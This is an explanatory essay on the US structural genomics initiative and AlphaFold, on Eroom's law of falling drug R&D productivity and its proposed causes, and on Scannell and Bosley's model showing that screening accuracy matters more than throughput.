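The table below follows targets through two centres. The Northeast Structural Genomics Consortium (NESG) was one of the initiative's four large centres, and its figures cover its complete history. Its structure count is the number of entries Michalska and Joachimiak list for it, including some solved by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which needs no crystal. SSGCID in Seattle does similar work on infectious diseases for another US institute. Its figures come from *Structural genomics of infectious disease drug targets* and show where its targets stood in 2011. The 240 targets with a solved structure include 14 solved by NMR.

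| Stage reached | NESG | SSGCID |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned | 25,924 (100%) | 4,178 (100%) |
| Expressed | 18,992 (73%) | – |
| Expressed in soluble form | 13,946 (54%) | 2,376 (57%) |
| Purified | 6,493 (25%) | 1,483 (35%) |
| Gave usable crystals | – | 726 (17%) |
| Structure solved | about 1,234 (5%) | 240 (6%) |

Some of the proteins that dropped out had not failed. NESG tried to purify only 8,691 of its 13,946 soluble proteins, and SSGCID was still working on some of its targets.

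An earlier analysis of target lists from many centres, *The structural genomics experimental pipeline*, found that a protein had about a 45% chance of getting through each of four stages: cloning, expression, purification and crystallisation. About 80% of the proteins that gave X-ray data then led to a structure. Multiplying these gives:

0.45 × 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.8 = 3.3%

At that rate a centre needs about 30 targets for each structure. The same targets would give 25% more structures if the last stage never failed, and twice as many if the success rate of crystallisation alone rose from 45% to 90%. Faster data collection does not change any of these success rates.

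The analysis found no clear bottleneck among the four stages, but the 2007 panel called the production of soluble protein the narrowest bottleneck in structural biology. The panel was considering a wider range of proteins, including human proteins and proteins in cell membranes, which are much harder to produce than the bacterial proteins that most of the pipelines mainly handled.

These stages were hard to automate because proteins differ so much from one another. All DNA has nearly the same chemistry, so one sequencing recipe works for almost any genome. A protein may clump together inside the bacteria, fall apart during purification or have loose ends that stop it from packing into a crystal. A robot can try hundreds of solutions, but none may work if the protein is too floppy. *In Situ Proteolysis to Generate Crystals for Structure Determination* (Wernimont and Edwards, 2009) reports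 that about 30 of every 100 purified proteins form crystals, and only 13 to 15 form crystals good enough for a structure. It also describes a partial remedy: adding a trace of an enzyme that cuts proteins rescued 10 of 69 proteins that had failed before.

The centres could also try several relatives of the same protein. Elsliger, Deacon and colleagues (2010), in *The JCSG high-throughput structural biology pipeline*, explain that their centre sent related proteins through the pipeline together to raise the chance that one would yield a structure. If each has a 5% chance and the chances are independent, 20 relatives give a 64% chance of at least one structure. This is a good strategy for someone who wants one structure from every family, but a biologist who needs the structure of one specific human protein still has a 5% chance of getting it.

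### New families and their cost

The initiative's main goal until 2010 was to solve representative structures across protein families. Members of a family have similar sequences and usually fold in similar ways, so researchers can use one solved structure as a template to model the others, a method called homology modelling.

Chandonia and Brenner, who worked with one of the pilot centres, compared the cost of new kinds of structure. The cost ranges for ordinary laboratories are wide because NIGMS never published the method behind its estimate.

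| Cost per | Initiative's centres | Ordinary laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Structure less than 30% identical in sequence to any solved before | $364,000 | $532,000–1.9 million |
| First structure in a family | $1.0 million | $1.5–5.5 million |
| New fold, or new group of distantly related families | $2.2 million | $2.0–7.3 million |

Automated centres around the world solved about 20% of new structures but about half of the first structures in a family. By this measure they did what NIGMS had asked for. But the total number of families getting a first structure had stayed at around 20 a month since 1999, because ordinary laboratories were solving fewer first structures. Nearly two decades later the rate was no higher. Chandonia and Brenner, in *Structural Genomics' Role in Innovative Structure Characterization*, report that researchers now solve over 1,000 structures a month and that fewer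 than 2% are the first in their family, or about 20 a month.

One possible reason is that ordinary laboratories left new families to the automated centres, so that some of the gain was only a change in who did the work. Another is that the easy families were running out, and the rate would have dropped without the centres. The second probably matters more, because new structures from ordinary laboratories were already becoming less novel in the 1990s. In 2007 the biologist Michael Levitt found that the initiative had reversed a decline in the number of novel structures.

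### The critics and the replies

In *An idea whose time has gone* (2007), Gregory Petsko, a crystallographer at Brandeis University, argued that the catalogue would be of little use even if the centres completed it. He wrote that homology models are inaccurate when two sequences are less than about 50% identical, which is most of the time, and that such proteins often have different functions anyway. He also argued that biochemical problems, rather than solving structures, usually held up good projects. Petsko estimated that the initiative's $60 million a year could pay for 100 to 200 ordinary research grants.

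The NIGMS panel praised the technology in December 2007 but agreed with much of this. Its main objections were:

- The goal kept moving. A large survey had sorted known protein sequences into about 300,000 clusters. About 10,000 contained a solved structure, and roughly 1,500 of those came from the initiative, or 0.5% of the total. Meanwhile sequencing kept turning up new families.
- The pipeline favoured proteins that were easy to produce and crystallise, and the committee that chose targets included no cell biologists or geneticists.
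- The structures had little value for designing drugs. The details of the site where a drug binds begin to differ once two proteins are less than about 80% identical, so a company needs the structure of its actual target or a very close relative.
- Most structures went into the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of protein structures, without a published paper, and few biologists looked there.

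Citations also suggest that other scientists made less use of the centres' work. For structures from 2001 and 2002, Chandonia and Brenner found a median of 4 citations for automated centres and 11.5 for other laboratories. A third of the centres' structures had no paper. Citations are an imperfect measure, because people can download and use a structure without citing anything.

Jeremy Berg, then the director of NIGMS, replied that most newly discovered families are tiny and that most new sequences belong to known families. Counting every cluster equally therefore makes progress look much slower than it was. He also pointed out that about 35% of the initiative's structures belonged to proteins whose functions were known from experiments, and another 45% to proteins whose functions had been predicted by computer. The structural biologist Gaetano Montelione, who led one of the centres, similarly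 argued for concentrating on large families, because each new structure there helps researchers model many other proteins. By one estimate quoted in Science, the initiative's structures made more than 40,000 additional models possible.

Berg doubted that closing the initiative would help other structural biologists much. The money would return to the institute's general budget, and structural biologists' share of it might rise from 6.3% to 6.7%. The people who lost their jobs at the centres would also compete for the same grants.

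The replies answer the complaint about the growing number of protein families fairly well, but they do much less to show that biologists were using the structures. Janet Smith, who chaired the panel, contrasted the initiative with the Human Genome Project, which produced data that scientists started using immediately.

### Choosing targets with biologists

In the second phase, the four large centres spent about 30% of their effort on proteins that other scientists had nominated or that fitted a biomedical theme. Such proteins became the majority in the PSI:Biology phase, which began in 2010. One centre's partnership with researchers who study natural products led to 68 structures and 38 papers.

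Some projects produced fewer structures because their targets were harder. The GPCR Network studied a group of cell-membrane receptors that about a third of approved drugs act on. Michalska and Joachimiak list 52 structures from it, compared with 1,955 from Joachimiak's centre. Each of those 52 may well have been more useful to drug researchers than dozens of structures of bacterial proteins with unknown functions.

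NIGMS announced in September 2013 that it would close the initiative. Scientific American's *Two 'Big Science' NIH Programs Get the Ax* reports that an advisory council considered the programme successful but thought it had run its course. Budgets had also shrunk, and the US National Institutes of Health, which includes NIGMS, was rejecting more than 80% of grant applications. Steven Almo, who led one of the centres, was disappointed that the initiative was ending just as its new phase was becoming productive.

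Two centres for infectious diseases, which another institute had funded since 2007, continued. Outside scientists suggested more than half of the proteins whose structures the centres solved. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers published over 1,200 structures of the virus's proteins in little more than a year, and the two centres contributed about 10% of them. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, an international effort had produced about 20 structures in four years. Much of the difference is because far more laboratories worked on COVID-19 and because newer electron microscopes do not need crystals.

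### AlphaFold's use of the public structures

In 2020 AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, won CASP, a contest in which researchers predict structures that laboratories have solved but not yet made public. Its predictions for most of the proteins were nearly as accurate as experiments. In 2022 DeepMind released predictions for over 200 million proteins. This largely achieved the original aim of structural genomics, which was to solve representative proteins and model the rest.

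AlphaFold was trained on solved structures from the Protein Data Bank. To predict a protein's shape, it also compares the sequences of related proteins from many species, because two amino acids that tend to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded protein. AlphaFold therefore depended on cheap sequencing as well as on solved structures.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on structures released up to April 2018, when the archive held roughly 140,000 entries. Michalska and Joachimiak count over 14,000 structures from structural genomics programmes worldwide by 2021, so those programmes supplied about a tenth of the entries. The US initiative supplied 5 to 7%.

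These shares probably understate the contribution, because many entries in the archive show the same few proteins. During training, DeepMind gave less weight to each member of a large group of similar proteins, so unusual structures counted for more. The 2007 panel found that 71% of the initiative's structures were novel, compared with 16% of those from outside its large centres. If both rates had applied to the whole archive in 2018, structural genomics would have supplied about a third of the distinct proteins. That is an upper estimate, since programmes in other countries aimed less at novelty.

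Even so, AlphaFold might have worked nearly as well without these structures. Mohammed AlQuraishi's group at Columbia University trained a copy of AlphaFold 2 on only about 10,000 protein chains and got close to the accuracy of the full version. The chains came from the whole archive, so they included some structural genomics proteins. A better test would be to train the model without any of those proteins and measure how much worse its predictions become, especially for unusual protein families.

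The initiative's structures also helped modellers tell which methods worked. CASP needs newly solved proteins whose structures nobody can look up, and for several years the initiative supplied most of them. Standley, Nakanishi and colleagues (2022), in *The evolution of structural genomics*, add that the large number of structures led to new databases and software that later computational work could build on.

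AlphaFold makes the initiative look better, but only moderately. If NIGMS had given the same $1 billion or so to ordinary laboratories at $250,000 to $300,000 per structure, they would have solved about 3,500 to 4,200 structures. The archive would have been at most 4% smaller in 2018, although it would have lacked a larger share of its unusual proteins. The laboratories would also have learned more about what their proteins do. Still, the panel was too pessimistic when it called the initiative's basic concept seriously flawed. It saw no compelling evidence that more novel structures would decisively improve homology modelling. That was reasonable given the methods of 2007, but a much better method for learning from the same archive arrived 13 years later.

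### What a predicted structure leaves out

A predicted structure doesn't establish what the protein does. According to Berg's figures, about 20% of the initiative's proteins had no assigned function even after the centres solved their structures by experiment. A structure can suggest which molecules might fit into a pocket in the protein, but researchers still have to test whether they bind and what happens in the cell when they do.

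Proteins also change shape. Petsko gives the example of the leukaemia drug Gleevec, which blocks a protein that switches between an open and a closed form. Gleevec binds to the closed form, but the only structure known while Novartis was developing the drug showed the open one. AlphaFold usually predicts a single shape, which may be the wrong one for a particular drug. Newer versions can also predict how a protein binds other molecules, but they still give little information about how often it switches between shapes.

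A structure also does not show whether acting on the protein would help a patient, which companies still have to find out in trials. Suppose a company needs 14 years to bring a drug to market and spends two of them waiting for the structure of its target. An instant, perfect prediction would make the project 1.17 times as fast. The real gain is usually smaller, because companies can screen compounds without a structure, as they did throughout the 1990s.

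## Eroom's law: why drugs cost more as research tools got cheaper

In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and three co-authors found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of industry research spending halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010, a fall of around 80-fold. They called this Eroom's law, "Moore" spelled backwards, to contrast it with the rapid improvement in computer chips over much of the same period.

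Halving every nine years for 60 years would give a fall of about 100-fold, the figure Scannell uses in a later essay for the OECD. An 80-fold fall over the same 60 years means halving every nine and a half years.

### How they measured it

Scannell and co-authors counted new molecular entities and new biologics, meaning drugs whose active ingredient the FDA had not approved before. They divided this count by the research spending that companies reported to their US trade association.

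The fall in drugs per dollar comes almost entirely from higher spending. According to Scannell, approvals ranged from 20 to 30 a year until around 2010. In *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies*, Schuhmacher, Gassmann and Hinder (2016) quote an estimate that research costs grew by 8.6% a year above inflation between 1950 and 2009, or about 130-fold in total. If spending rose 130-fold while drugs per dollar fell 80-fold, yearly approvals must have risen about 1.6-fold.

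The measure has several weaknesses:

- It ignores how useful a drug is. A COVID-19 vaccine that protects billions of people counts the same as a cancer drug that adds a few weeks of life. Many early drugs were also useless. When the FDA had experts review more than 3,000 products from 1938 to 1962, they found nearly a third ineffective. Removing a third of the drugs from the 1950 count would reduce the fall from 80-fold to about 53-fold.
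- The spending includes work that the count leaves out. Schuhmacher and colleagues cite industry data in which 25.7% of research costs went on launching drugs in more countries and extending existing products.
- Outsiders can check few of the costs. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* reports that researchers found financial details for only 63 of 355 drugs from 2009 to 2018, mostly from small and mid-sized companies. The median for those was $985 million, while a study of confidential data from ten large companies gave a mean of about $2.8 billion.
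- Money spent this year pays for drugs that arrive about ten years from now.

The delay between research spending and drug approval has little effect on the trend. With spending growing at 8.6% a year, comparing approvals with the spending of ten years earlier makes every drug look 2.3 times cheaper. This factor is the same in every decade, so the number of drugs approved per dollar still falls at the same rate. Scannell and co-authors tried a five-year delay and found much the same trend.

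Figures for single companies are much less reliable. Schuhmacher and colleagues calculated that Novartis spent $5.5 billion per new drug from 2006 to 2014, with 13 approvals. Abbott and its successor AbbVie spent $31.3 billion and had one approval, so a second approval would have halved their cost per drug. These problems could considerably change the size of the industry-wide fall, but they are very unlikely to account for all of an 80-fold change.

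### The four proposed causes

Scannell and co-authors call one cause the "better than the Beatles" problem. New drugs have to compete with old ones, roughly as new songs would if each had to beat the Beatles' whole catalogue, the catalogue was free and nobody ever got bored of it. When a patent expires, other companies sell generic copies, often at about a tenth of the price of new branded drugs. According to Scannell, generics rose from about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 to over 90%.

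Good existing drugs also make trials larger. Suppose a drug cuts the share of patients who have a heart attack from 10% to 7%. A trial against a placebo needs about 1,400 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Once everyone takes that drug, a trial of a successor that cuts the share from 7% to 6% needs about 9,700 in each group.

This is different from running out of ideas, because chemists may find antidepressants as easily as ever. But health systems have little reason to pay for a new one that is no better than a cheap generic. Companies therefore move to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where far more candidates fail.

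The "cautious regulator" problem is that regulators tighten their rules after each drug scandal and rarely loosen them. In 2007 an analysis linked the diabetes drug rosiglitazone to heart attacks. The next year the FDA began asking makers of new diabetes drugs to show that their products did not greatly raise the risk of heart disease, which led to a series of expensive trials with thousands of patients each. A few found that the new drugs reduced deaths from heart disease.

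The average FDA review time fell from 37 months in 1984–1985 to 12.7 months in 1998–1999, according to a study cited in *Time and Success Rate of Pharmaceutical R&D* (Kimmitt and Vieira, 2020). Costs per drug kept rising in those years, so any effect of regulation probably came from the evidence the FDA required rather than from the wait for its decision.

The tendency to "throw money at it" comes from decades of high profits and the advantage of launching first. Scannell reports that the industry's profits were roughly twice its research spending in the early 1960s but are now less than it spends on research. Companies often spend the money on the same idea as their competitors. Pfizer, Roche, Lilly and Merck each developed a drug that raises "good" cholesterol by blocking a protein called CETP, and they tested the four drugs in more than 70,000 patients. Pfizer's drug failed in 2006, but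 the other companies had some reason to continue because it also raised blood pressure. The next two drugs failed as well, and Merck's had such a small benefit that the company never applied for approval.

The last cause is what the paper calls the "basic research–brute force" bias. Companies overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening would improve a drug's chances in patients. Lilly's Alzheimer's drug semagacestat is an example. Genetic evidence linked the disease to amyloid, a protein fragment that builds up in patients' brains, so Lilly developed a compound that blocks an enzyme needed to make it. The drug reduced amyloid production in people. But in trials with more than 2,600 patients, those who took it got worse faster than those on a placebo, possibly because the enzyme also cuts many other proteins. Lilly stopped developing the drug in 2010. GSK's 70 antibacterial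 screens, which produced only five leads, are another example.

Scannell has since put most weight on the growing stock of generic drugs. He has also added a fifth explanation, that laboratory tests have become worse at predicting which drugs will work in patients.

### How much of the decline could automation explain?

| Cause | Would it have arisen without the new tools? |
|---|---|
| Better than the Beatles | Yes, since generics accumulate whenever drugs succeed |
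| Cautious regulator | Yes |
| Throw money at it | Mostly, though cheap screening gave companies more candidates to spend money on |
| Basic research and brute force | Only in part, since much of it was a response to the tools |

The first two are outside pressures that made drug development harder. Automation made their effects more visible, because a faster laboratory sends more candidates into trials that have become larger and stricter. The last is the only one in which automation itself could have made drug research less productive, by replacing better methods.

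The timing limits how much of the decline that effect can explain. If the 80-fold fall was steady, drugs per dollar had already fallen about 19-fold by 1990, when only a few companies had large robotic screens. They fell a further 4.3-fold between 1990 and 2010. Even if brute force caused all of the later fall, most of the decline needs another explanation. People were already worried before robotic screening began. Scannell mentions a 1980 article in *Nature* about what was slowing drug innovation.

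The decline continued at almost the same pace when the new tools came into use. If the tools did help, other obstacles to drug development must have grown at about the same time. That coincidence would not be very unlikely, because US health systems turned to generics from the 1980s onwards.

Companies seem to have fixed one cause of failure. Kimmitt and Vieira summarise a study of ten large companies in which about 40% of failures in 1991 happened because the body absorbed a drug poorly or broke it down too quickly. By 2000 far fewer drugs failed this way, probably in part because companies had begun to test for it in the laboratory. Yet in another study they cite, the overall share of drugs that got from Phase I to the market fell from 16.4% in 1996–1999 to 7.5% in 2008–2011. A drug that the body absorbs well can still fail in Phase II because it does not help patients, and by then the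 company has spent much more on it.

### What one approved drug costs, stage by stage

Steven Paul, the Lilly research head who complained about overloaded pipelines, and six colleagues modeled drug development in *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), using data from 13 large companies and from Lilly. Kimmitt and Vieira list the model's times and pass rates, and Schuhmacher and colleagues give its cost totals.

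| Stage | Years | Pass rate | Projects needed per approved drug | Cost per project ($m) | Cost per approved drug ($m) | With cost of capital ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target to hit | 1 | 80% | 24.3 | 1 | 24 | 94 |
| Hit to lead | 1.5 | 75% | 19.4 | 2.5 | 49 | 166 |
| Lead optimisation | 2 | 85% | 14.6 | 10 | 146 | 414 |
| Preclinical | 1 | 69% | 12.4 | 5 | 62 | 150 |
| Phase I | 1.5 | 54% | 8.6 | 15 | 128 | 273 |
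| Phase II | 2.5 | 34% | 4.6 | 40 | 185 | 319 |
| Phase III | 2.5 | 70% | 1.6 | 150 | 235 | 314 |
| Submission to launch | 1.5 | 91% | 1.1 | 40 | 44 | 48 |
| Total | 13.5 | 4.1% | | | 873 | 1,778 |

The number of projects comes from working backwards from one approval, which needs 1/0.91 = 1.1 submissions. Those need 1.1/0.70 = 1.6 drugs in Phase III, and so on back to about 24 projects at the start. The last column adds 11% a year for money that a company ties up until launch. This nearly quadruples the cost of finding hits, because companies pay for that about 13 years before they can sell the drug.

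Changing the inputs shows what different improvements would be worth:

| Change | Years | Cost per approved drug ($m) | With cost of capital ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 873 | 1,778 |
| Finding hits is instant and free | 12.5 | 849 | 1,684 |
| Everything before human trials is instant but costs the same | 8 | 873 | 1,601 |
| Everything before human trials is instant and free | 8 | 592 | 954 |
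| Phase II pass rate rises from 34% to 50% | 13.5 | 683 | 1,325 |
| Phase II pass rate doubles to 68% | 13.5 | 576 | 1,070 |

Perfecting screening, the stage that robots sped up most, would save one year and 3% of the spending. Making everything before human trials instant and free would deliver new drugs 1.7 times as fast and cut their cost, including capital, by 46%. However, about half of that cost saving would come from lead optimisation, the repeated redesign of molecules, which screening robots did little to speed up.

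Doubling the Phase II pass rate would reduce spending per drug slightly more than making early research free would, although it would not bring any single drug to patients sooner. *How to improve R&D productivity* also tested which inputs most affect the cost of a drug. According to *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (2025), four of the top six were success rates.

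Even if early research were free, the same budget would produce only about 1.5 times as many drugs, enough to make up for about five years of the decline known as Eroom's law.

The gain would also be easy to lose. If early research were free but the Phase II pass rate fell from 34% to 18%, spending per drug would return to $873 million. Kimmitt and Vieira report that the industry's pass rate fell from 28% in 2006–2007 to 18% in 2008–2009, though their figures don't link the drop to automation.

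The model's results depend on its pass rates, and estimates of these vary widely. The studies that Kimmitt and Vieira compare put Phase II success between about 20% and 58%. They cover different companies and years and treat missing trials differently. With the other inputs unchanged, raising Phase II success from 20% to 58% lowers the model's full cost of a drug from about $2.8 billion to $1.2 billion. The model also assumes that success rates at different stages are independent, but a more permissive Phase II could pass more bad drugs on to Phase III and lower the success rate there.

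### The upturn after 2010

In *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), Michael Ringel, Scannell and two co-authors reported that the decline in drugs per dollar had stopped around 2010 and begun to reverse. Yearly approvals roughly doubled. RAPS's *FDA sped progress for most of 2020s novel drugs* lists 59 approvals in 2018, 48 in 2019 and 53 in 2020. There were 50 in 2021, 37 in 2022, 55 in 2023 and 50 in 2024.

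Research spending grew more slowly than approvals. Schuhmacher and colleagues put worldwide spending at $108 billion in 2006 and $141 billion in 2015, a rise of 31%, more than half of which was inflation. Drugs per dollar therefore rose by somewhat less than a factor of two. This recovery is modest, since even a full doubling would undo only about nine of the 60 years of decline. It looks better compared with the old trend, under which drugs per dollar would have halved again by about 2019. Holding steady until then would have left them at twice the predicted level.

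Much of the increase came from drugs for rare diseases, which US law generally defines as those that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. These drugs made up 31 of the 53 approvals in 2020. The other 22 are about as many as the FDA used to approve in a year, although some of those earlier drugs were also for rare diseases. *Using four decades of FDA orphan drug designations to describe trends* reports that approvals and official designations of rare-disease drugs each nearly tripled in ten years.

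Scannell, citing the 2020 paper, notes that the number of eligible patients per new drug fell as approvals rose. If companies launch twice as many drugs but each suits a third as many people, the new drugs together reach fewer patients. Such drugs can still be very valuable to the people who get them, especially when no other treatment exists. But counting approvals makes the recovery look larger than counting patients would.

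There are several explanations for the upturn:

- Genetics helped companies choose better targets. *Future prospects for human genetics and genomics in drug discovery*, a 2023 review, gives it much of the credit, first for rare diseases and cancer and more recently for common diseases. Scannell partly agrees. When all patients share one faulty gene, researchers can build laboratory tests that predict fairly well what will help them.
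- Companies moved to less crowded markets. *The endless frontier*, a 2020 analysis by Fabio Pammolli and colleagues, points out that rare diseases suffer less from the "better than the Beatles" problem. A new drug may have no generic to beat.
- Regulators made approval easier. The Orphan Drug Act gives financial incentives for rare-disease drugs, and *The endless frontier* notes that such drugs make up most of the FDA's fast-track programmes.
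- Biological drugs improved. *The endless frontier* also mentions that companies had become much better at producing antibodies, many of them for cancer.

In one study in Kimmitt and Vieira's review, the share of drugs that got from Phase I to launch rose from 7.5% in 2008–2011 to 11.6% in 2012–2014. In another, it rose only from 6% in 2010–2012 to 7% in 2015–2017. Neither increase is large enough to double approvals, so companies must also have put more candidates into trials.

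Genetics probably cannot explain the whole upturn either. Given the share of projects with genetic support in Minikel and colleagues' data, that support would raise the overall success rate by only about 8%. The shift to rare diseases seems the best single explanation, because it combines better-understood targets with weaker competition and easier approval. Cheap sequencing contributed to that shift by identifying many of the faulty genes and making patients easier to find. Automated sequencing helped companies choose what to work on, which may be why its effect showed up in approvals when the gains in screening did not.

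### Has the decline ended?

Recent cost figures are less encouraging than the count of approvals. The consultancy Deloitte estimates the average cost of taking a drug from discovery to launch, based on drugs already in late-stage development. IntuitionLabs' *Cost to bring a drug to market* reports that this estimate rose 20%, from $2.229 billion in 2024 to $2.671 billion in 2025. Inflation explains only a small part of the increase. But the estimate depends on which companies and projects are sampled, so one year's increase does not establish a trend. It also measures something different from spending divided by approvals.

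The 80-fold decline in productivity covers the years up to 2010, so it can't show whether the decline continued afterwards. Some researchers still write as though it did. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a review from September 2026, cites the 80-fold figure and describes a persistent productivity crisis. Success rates do remain low. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*, a 2025 review, gives a rate of 7.9% for drugs that enter Phase I.

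Approvals of around 50 a year suggest that the steep decline in drugs per dollar has stopped. It is much less clear that productivity is still improving, because approvals have been roughly level since 2018 and any growth in spending above inflation would now lower the number of drugs per dollar. For common diseases, the decline may never have stopped. To find out, researchers would need separate spending figures for rare and common diseases, which companies rarely publish.

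## Why accurate tests matter more than numerous ones

One explanation for the rising cost of drugs is that laboratory tests have become worse at predicting which compounds will help patients. In Scannell and Bosley's model, even a small drop in accuracy can cancel out the benefit of testing ten times as many compounds. It is much less certain that accuracy has actually fallen, because hardly anyone has measured it.

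### How the model works

Each candidate has a laboratory test score and a true outcome, such as how well it would work in patients. Both follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them, ρ (rho), measures the test's predictive validity. If ρ is 1, the test ranks all candidates correctly, and if ρ is 0, using the test is no better than picking candidates at random.

1. The company tests its candidates and advances those that score above a threshold.
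2. A candidate counts as good if its true outcome is above a second threshold, such as the standard for approval. Stricter rules or better existing drugs raise this threshold.
3. Higher throughput allows a stricter test threshold. A company that needs one candidate and can test 100 takes the top hundredth, which starts 2.3 standard deviations above the average. If it can test 1,000, it takes the top thousandth, which starts at 3.1.

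The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good candidates that pass the test. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad candidates that pass. Each stage multiplies the ratio of good to bad candidates by TPR/FPR, so after three stages:

final ratio = starting ratio × (TPR₁/FPR₁) × (TPR₂/FPR₂) × (TPR₃/FPR₃)

The rates for the second and third stages apply to the candidates that got through the stage before.

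Suppose a company starts with one good candidate for every 1,000 bad ones and tests them in three stages. If each stage passes half of the good candidates and 5% of the bad ones, the ratio improves tenfold each time, and the company ends up with one good candidate for every bad one. If each stage passes 25% of the bad ones instead, the ratio only doubles each time, and the company ends up with one good candidate for every 125 bad ones.

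### Accuracy against throughput

If one candidate in 1,000 is good, the model gives these shares of good candidates among those that pass a single test:

| Correlation ρ | Top 1 in 100 pass | Top 1 in 10,000 pass | Top 1 in 1,000,000 pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 0.4 | 1.4% | 5% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 10% | 24% |
| 0.8 | 7% | 55% | 92% |

If the correlation between a compound's test score and how good it actually is is only 0.1, testing 10,000 times as many compounds raises the share of good ones from 0.2% to 0.5%. The extra testing mostly finds compounds with higher scores, which are only slightly more likely to be good.

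In *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, a 2022 follow-up, Scannell, Bosley and colleagues calculated that when one in 10,000 candidates passes, raising ρ from 0.4 to 0.5 helps about as much as testing 40 times as many candidates. Using the cost model that Steven Paul's group published in 2010, they also estimated that raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.6 would increase the value of a company's research nearly as much as doubling the profit from every drug it launches.

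Throughput matters a great deal when the test is already accurate. With ρ at 0.8, selecting the top ten-thousandth of candidates instead of the top hundredth raises the share that are good from 7% to 55%. Accuracy also helps more with high throughput. Even a perfect test could not get above 10% in the first column, because ten candidates in 1,000 pass and only one in 1,000 is good.

The comparison also doesn't account for how hard each improvement is. Engineers know how to make a robot test ten times as many compounds, but for many diseases nobody knows how to raise ρ by 0.1.

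Scannell and Bosley repeated the analysis with distributions other than the bell curve and mostly got similar results. The results apply to searches in which few candidates are good, so they fit choosing compounds for human trials better than they fit the trials themselves. They could also apply outside medicine, such as when AI researchers use small experiments to guess what will work in large models.

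### Several tests in a row

A company might hope to make up for poor tests by using more of them. In the next example, 100 of 1,000 candidates are good, and each test on its own would pass the 100 that score highest. All the tests correlate equally with the true outcome and with one another. The last column shows how many of the good candidates get through.

| Tests in a row | Correlation | Candidates screened per success | Good candidates found, of 100 |
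|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 14 | 71 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 33 | 30 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 70 | 14 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 22 | 45 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 739 | 1.4 |

One test at 0.9 finds five times as many good candidates as three tests at 0.6, and a larger share of the candidates it passes are good. Adding tests lowers the share of bad candidates among those that pass. At 0.9, that share falls from about 29% with one test to 9% with four, but the four tests reject more than half of the good candidates. Four tests at 0.3 reject nearly all of the good candidates, and 52% of the candidates that pass are still bad.

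### When a second test makes the choice worse

Suppose a company screens compounds on a purified protein, a test that favours heavy, greasy molecules, and then adds a second test with the same bias on a similar protein. Compounds that pass both tests are even more likely to be greasy, but the company may be convinced that it has found a promising drug because the tests agree.

Suppose one test correlates 0.5 with the true outcome, and a second correlates 0.8 with the first test but only 0.2 with the outcome. If a tenth of the candidates are good and each test passes the top tenth, about 32% of those that pass the first test are good, compared with about 27% of those that pass both.

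This happens because the second test shares much of the first test's error. Among candidates with the same score on the first test, a higher score on the second predicts a worse outcome whenever the second test's correlation with the outcome (0.2) is smaller than the product of the other two correlations (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4).

A useful second test correlates with the outcome but not much with the first test. This is why toxicity tests work well after potency tests. But few candidates do well on several unrelated tests, so the company has to screen more candidates. Scannell and colleagues apply the same logic to a dispute about cancer cell lines, in which critics say that different laboratories' tests disagree. If the critics are right, combining the results would be more useful than if all the tests agreed, provided researchers can learn something about patients from each test.

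### Tests that retire themselves

Scannell and Bosley used the model to suggest one reason why drugs per dollar halved every nine years. A good disease model, such as an animal or cell culture that responds to drugs much as patients do, leads to good drugs. Once these become cheap generics, companies lose interest in both the disease and the model. Poor models stay in use because the diseases they represent remain uncured.

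Laboratory models of stomach acid secretion led to two classes of drugs that treat ulcers safely and well, so companies have little reason to use those models again.

The average accuracy of the tests in use can therefore fall even though no test gets worse. Suppose companies work on ten diseases, five with tests at ρ = 0.7 and five at 0.3. One candidate in 1,000 is good, and the top one in 10,000 passes. On average, about 18% of the selected candidates are good. Once companies have solved the first five diseases, the average drops to about 2%. Testing 10,000 times as many candidates would raise it only to about 8%.

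In cancer research, some models stayed in use. The US National Cancer Institute routinely screened compounds on two mouse leukaemias from 1955 and switched to 60 human cancer cell lines in 1985. Such cells grow fast, as do some blood cancers, which double in mass within one to four days, but some colon cancers take ten weeks or more. Drugs from these screens cured many childhood leukaemias and testicular cancers, but most patients with advanced cancer gained little. The results of a test can therefore correlate well with patients' responses in one disease and poorly in another, and companies may not notice when they move from the first to the second.

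Scannell and Bosley also suspect that companies gave up accuracy for speed. A manager can easily report how many compounds a laboratory tested last year, but can at best make an educated guess about how well its test predicts patients' results. Automation could have contributed directly to the decline in this way, but even without it, good models would have fallen out of use once they had led to effective drugs.

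Antibiotics are the favourite example of giving up too much accuracy to run more tests. In the early 1930s Gerhard Domagk tested probably no more than several hundred dyes, using infected mice as well as bacteria in a dish. In 1932 one dye protected the mice but did nothing in the dish, because it becomes active only after the body converts it. A company that relied on the dish alone would have rejected this dye, which led to Prontosil, the first sulfa drug.

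In the model, the best of 200 compounds from a test with ρ = 0.8 is more likely to work than the best of 10 million from a test with ρ = 0.2. If one compound in 1,000 is good, the chances are roughly 10% and 2%. But Scannell and colleagues chose these correlations to show that this result is possible, and nobody has measured the real ones. The comparison also relies on Domagk, a famous success, and leaves out anyone who tested a few hundred compounds in mice and found nothing. The later companies were mostly looking for drugs against many species of bacteria at once, which is harder.

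### What the model leaves open

The mathematics shows that results depend strongly on ρ when good candidates are rare. It cannot show that ρ has fallen since 1950, which Scannell and Bosley present as a hypothesis.

A rising standard for new drugs would look much like a fall in test accuracy. If a test with ρ = 0.5 passes the top one in 10,000 candidates, and one candidate in 1,000 is good, then 10% of those that pass are good. If better existing drugs raise the standard so that only one candidate in 10,000 is good, the figure drops to 2.3%. A fall in ρ from 0.5 to 0.3 under the original standard would have the same effect.

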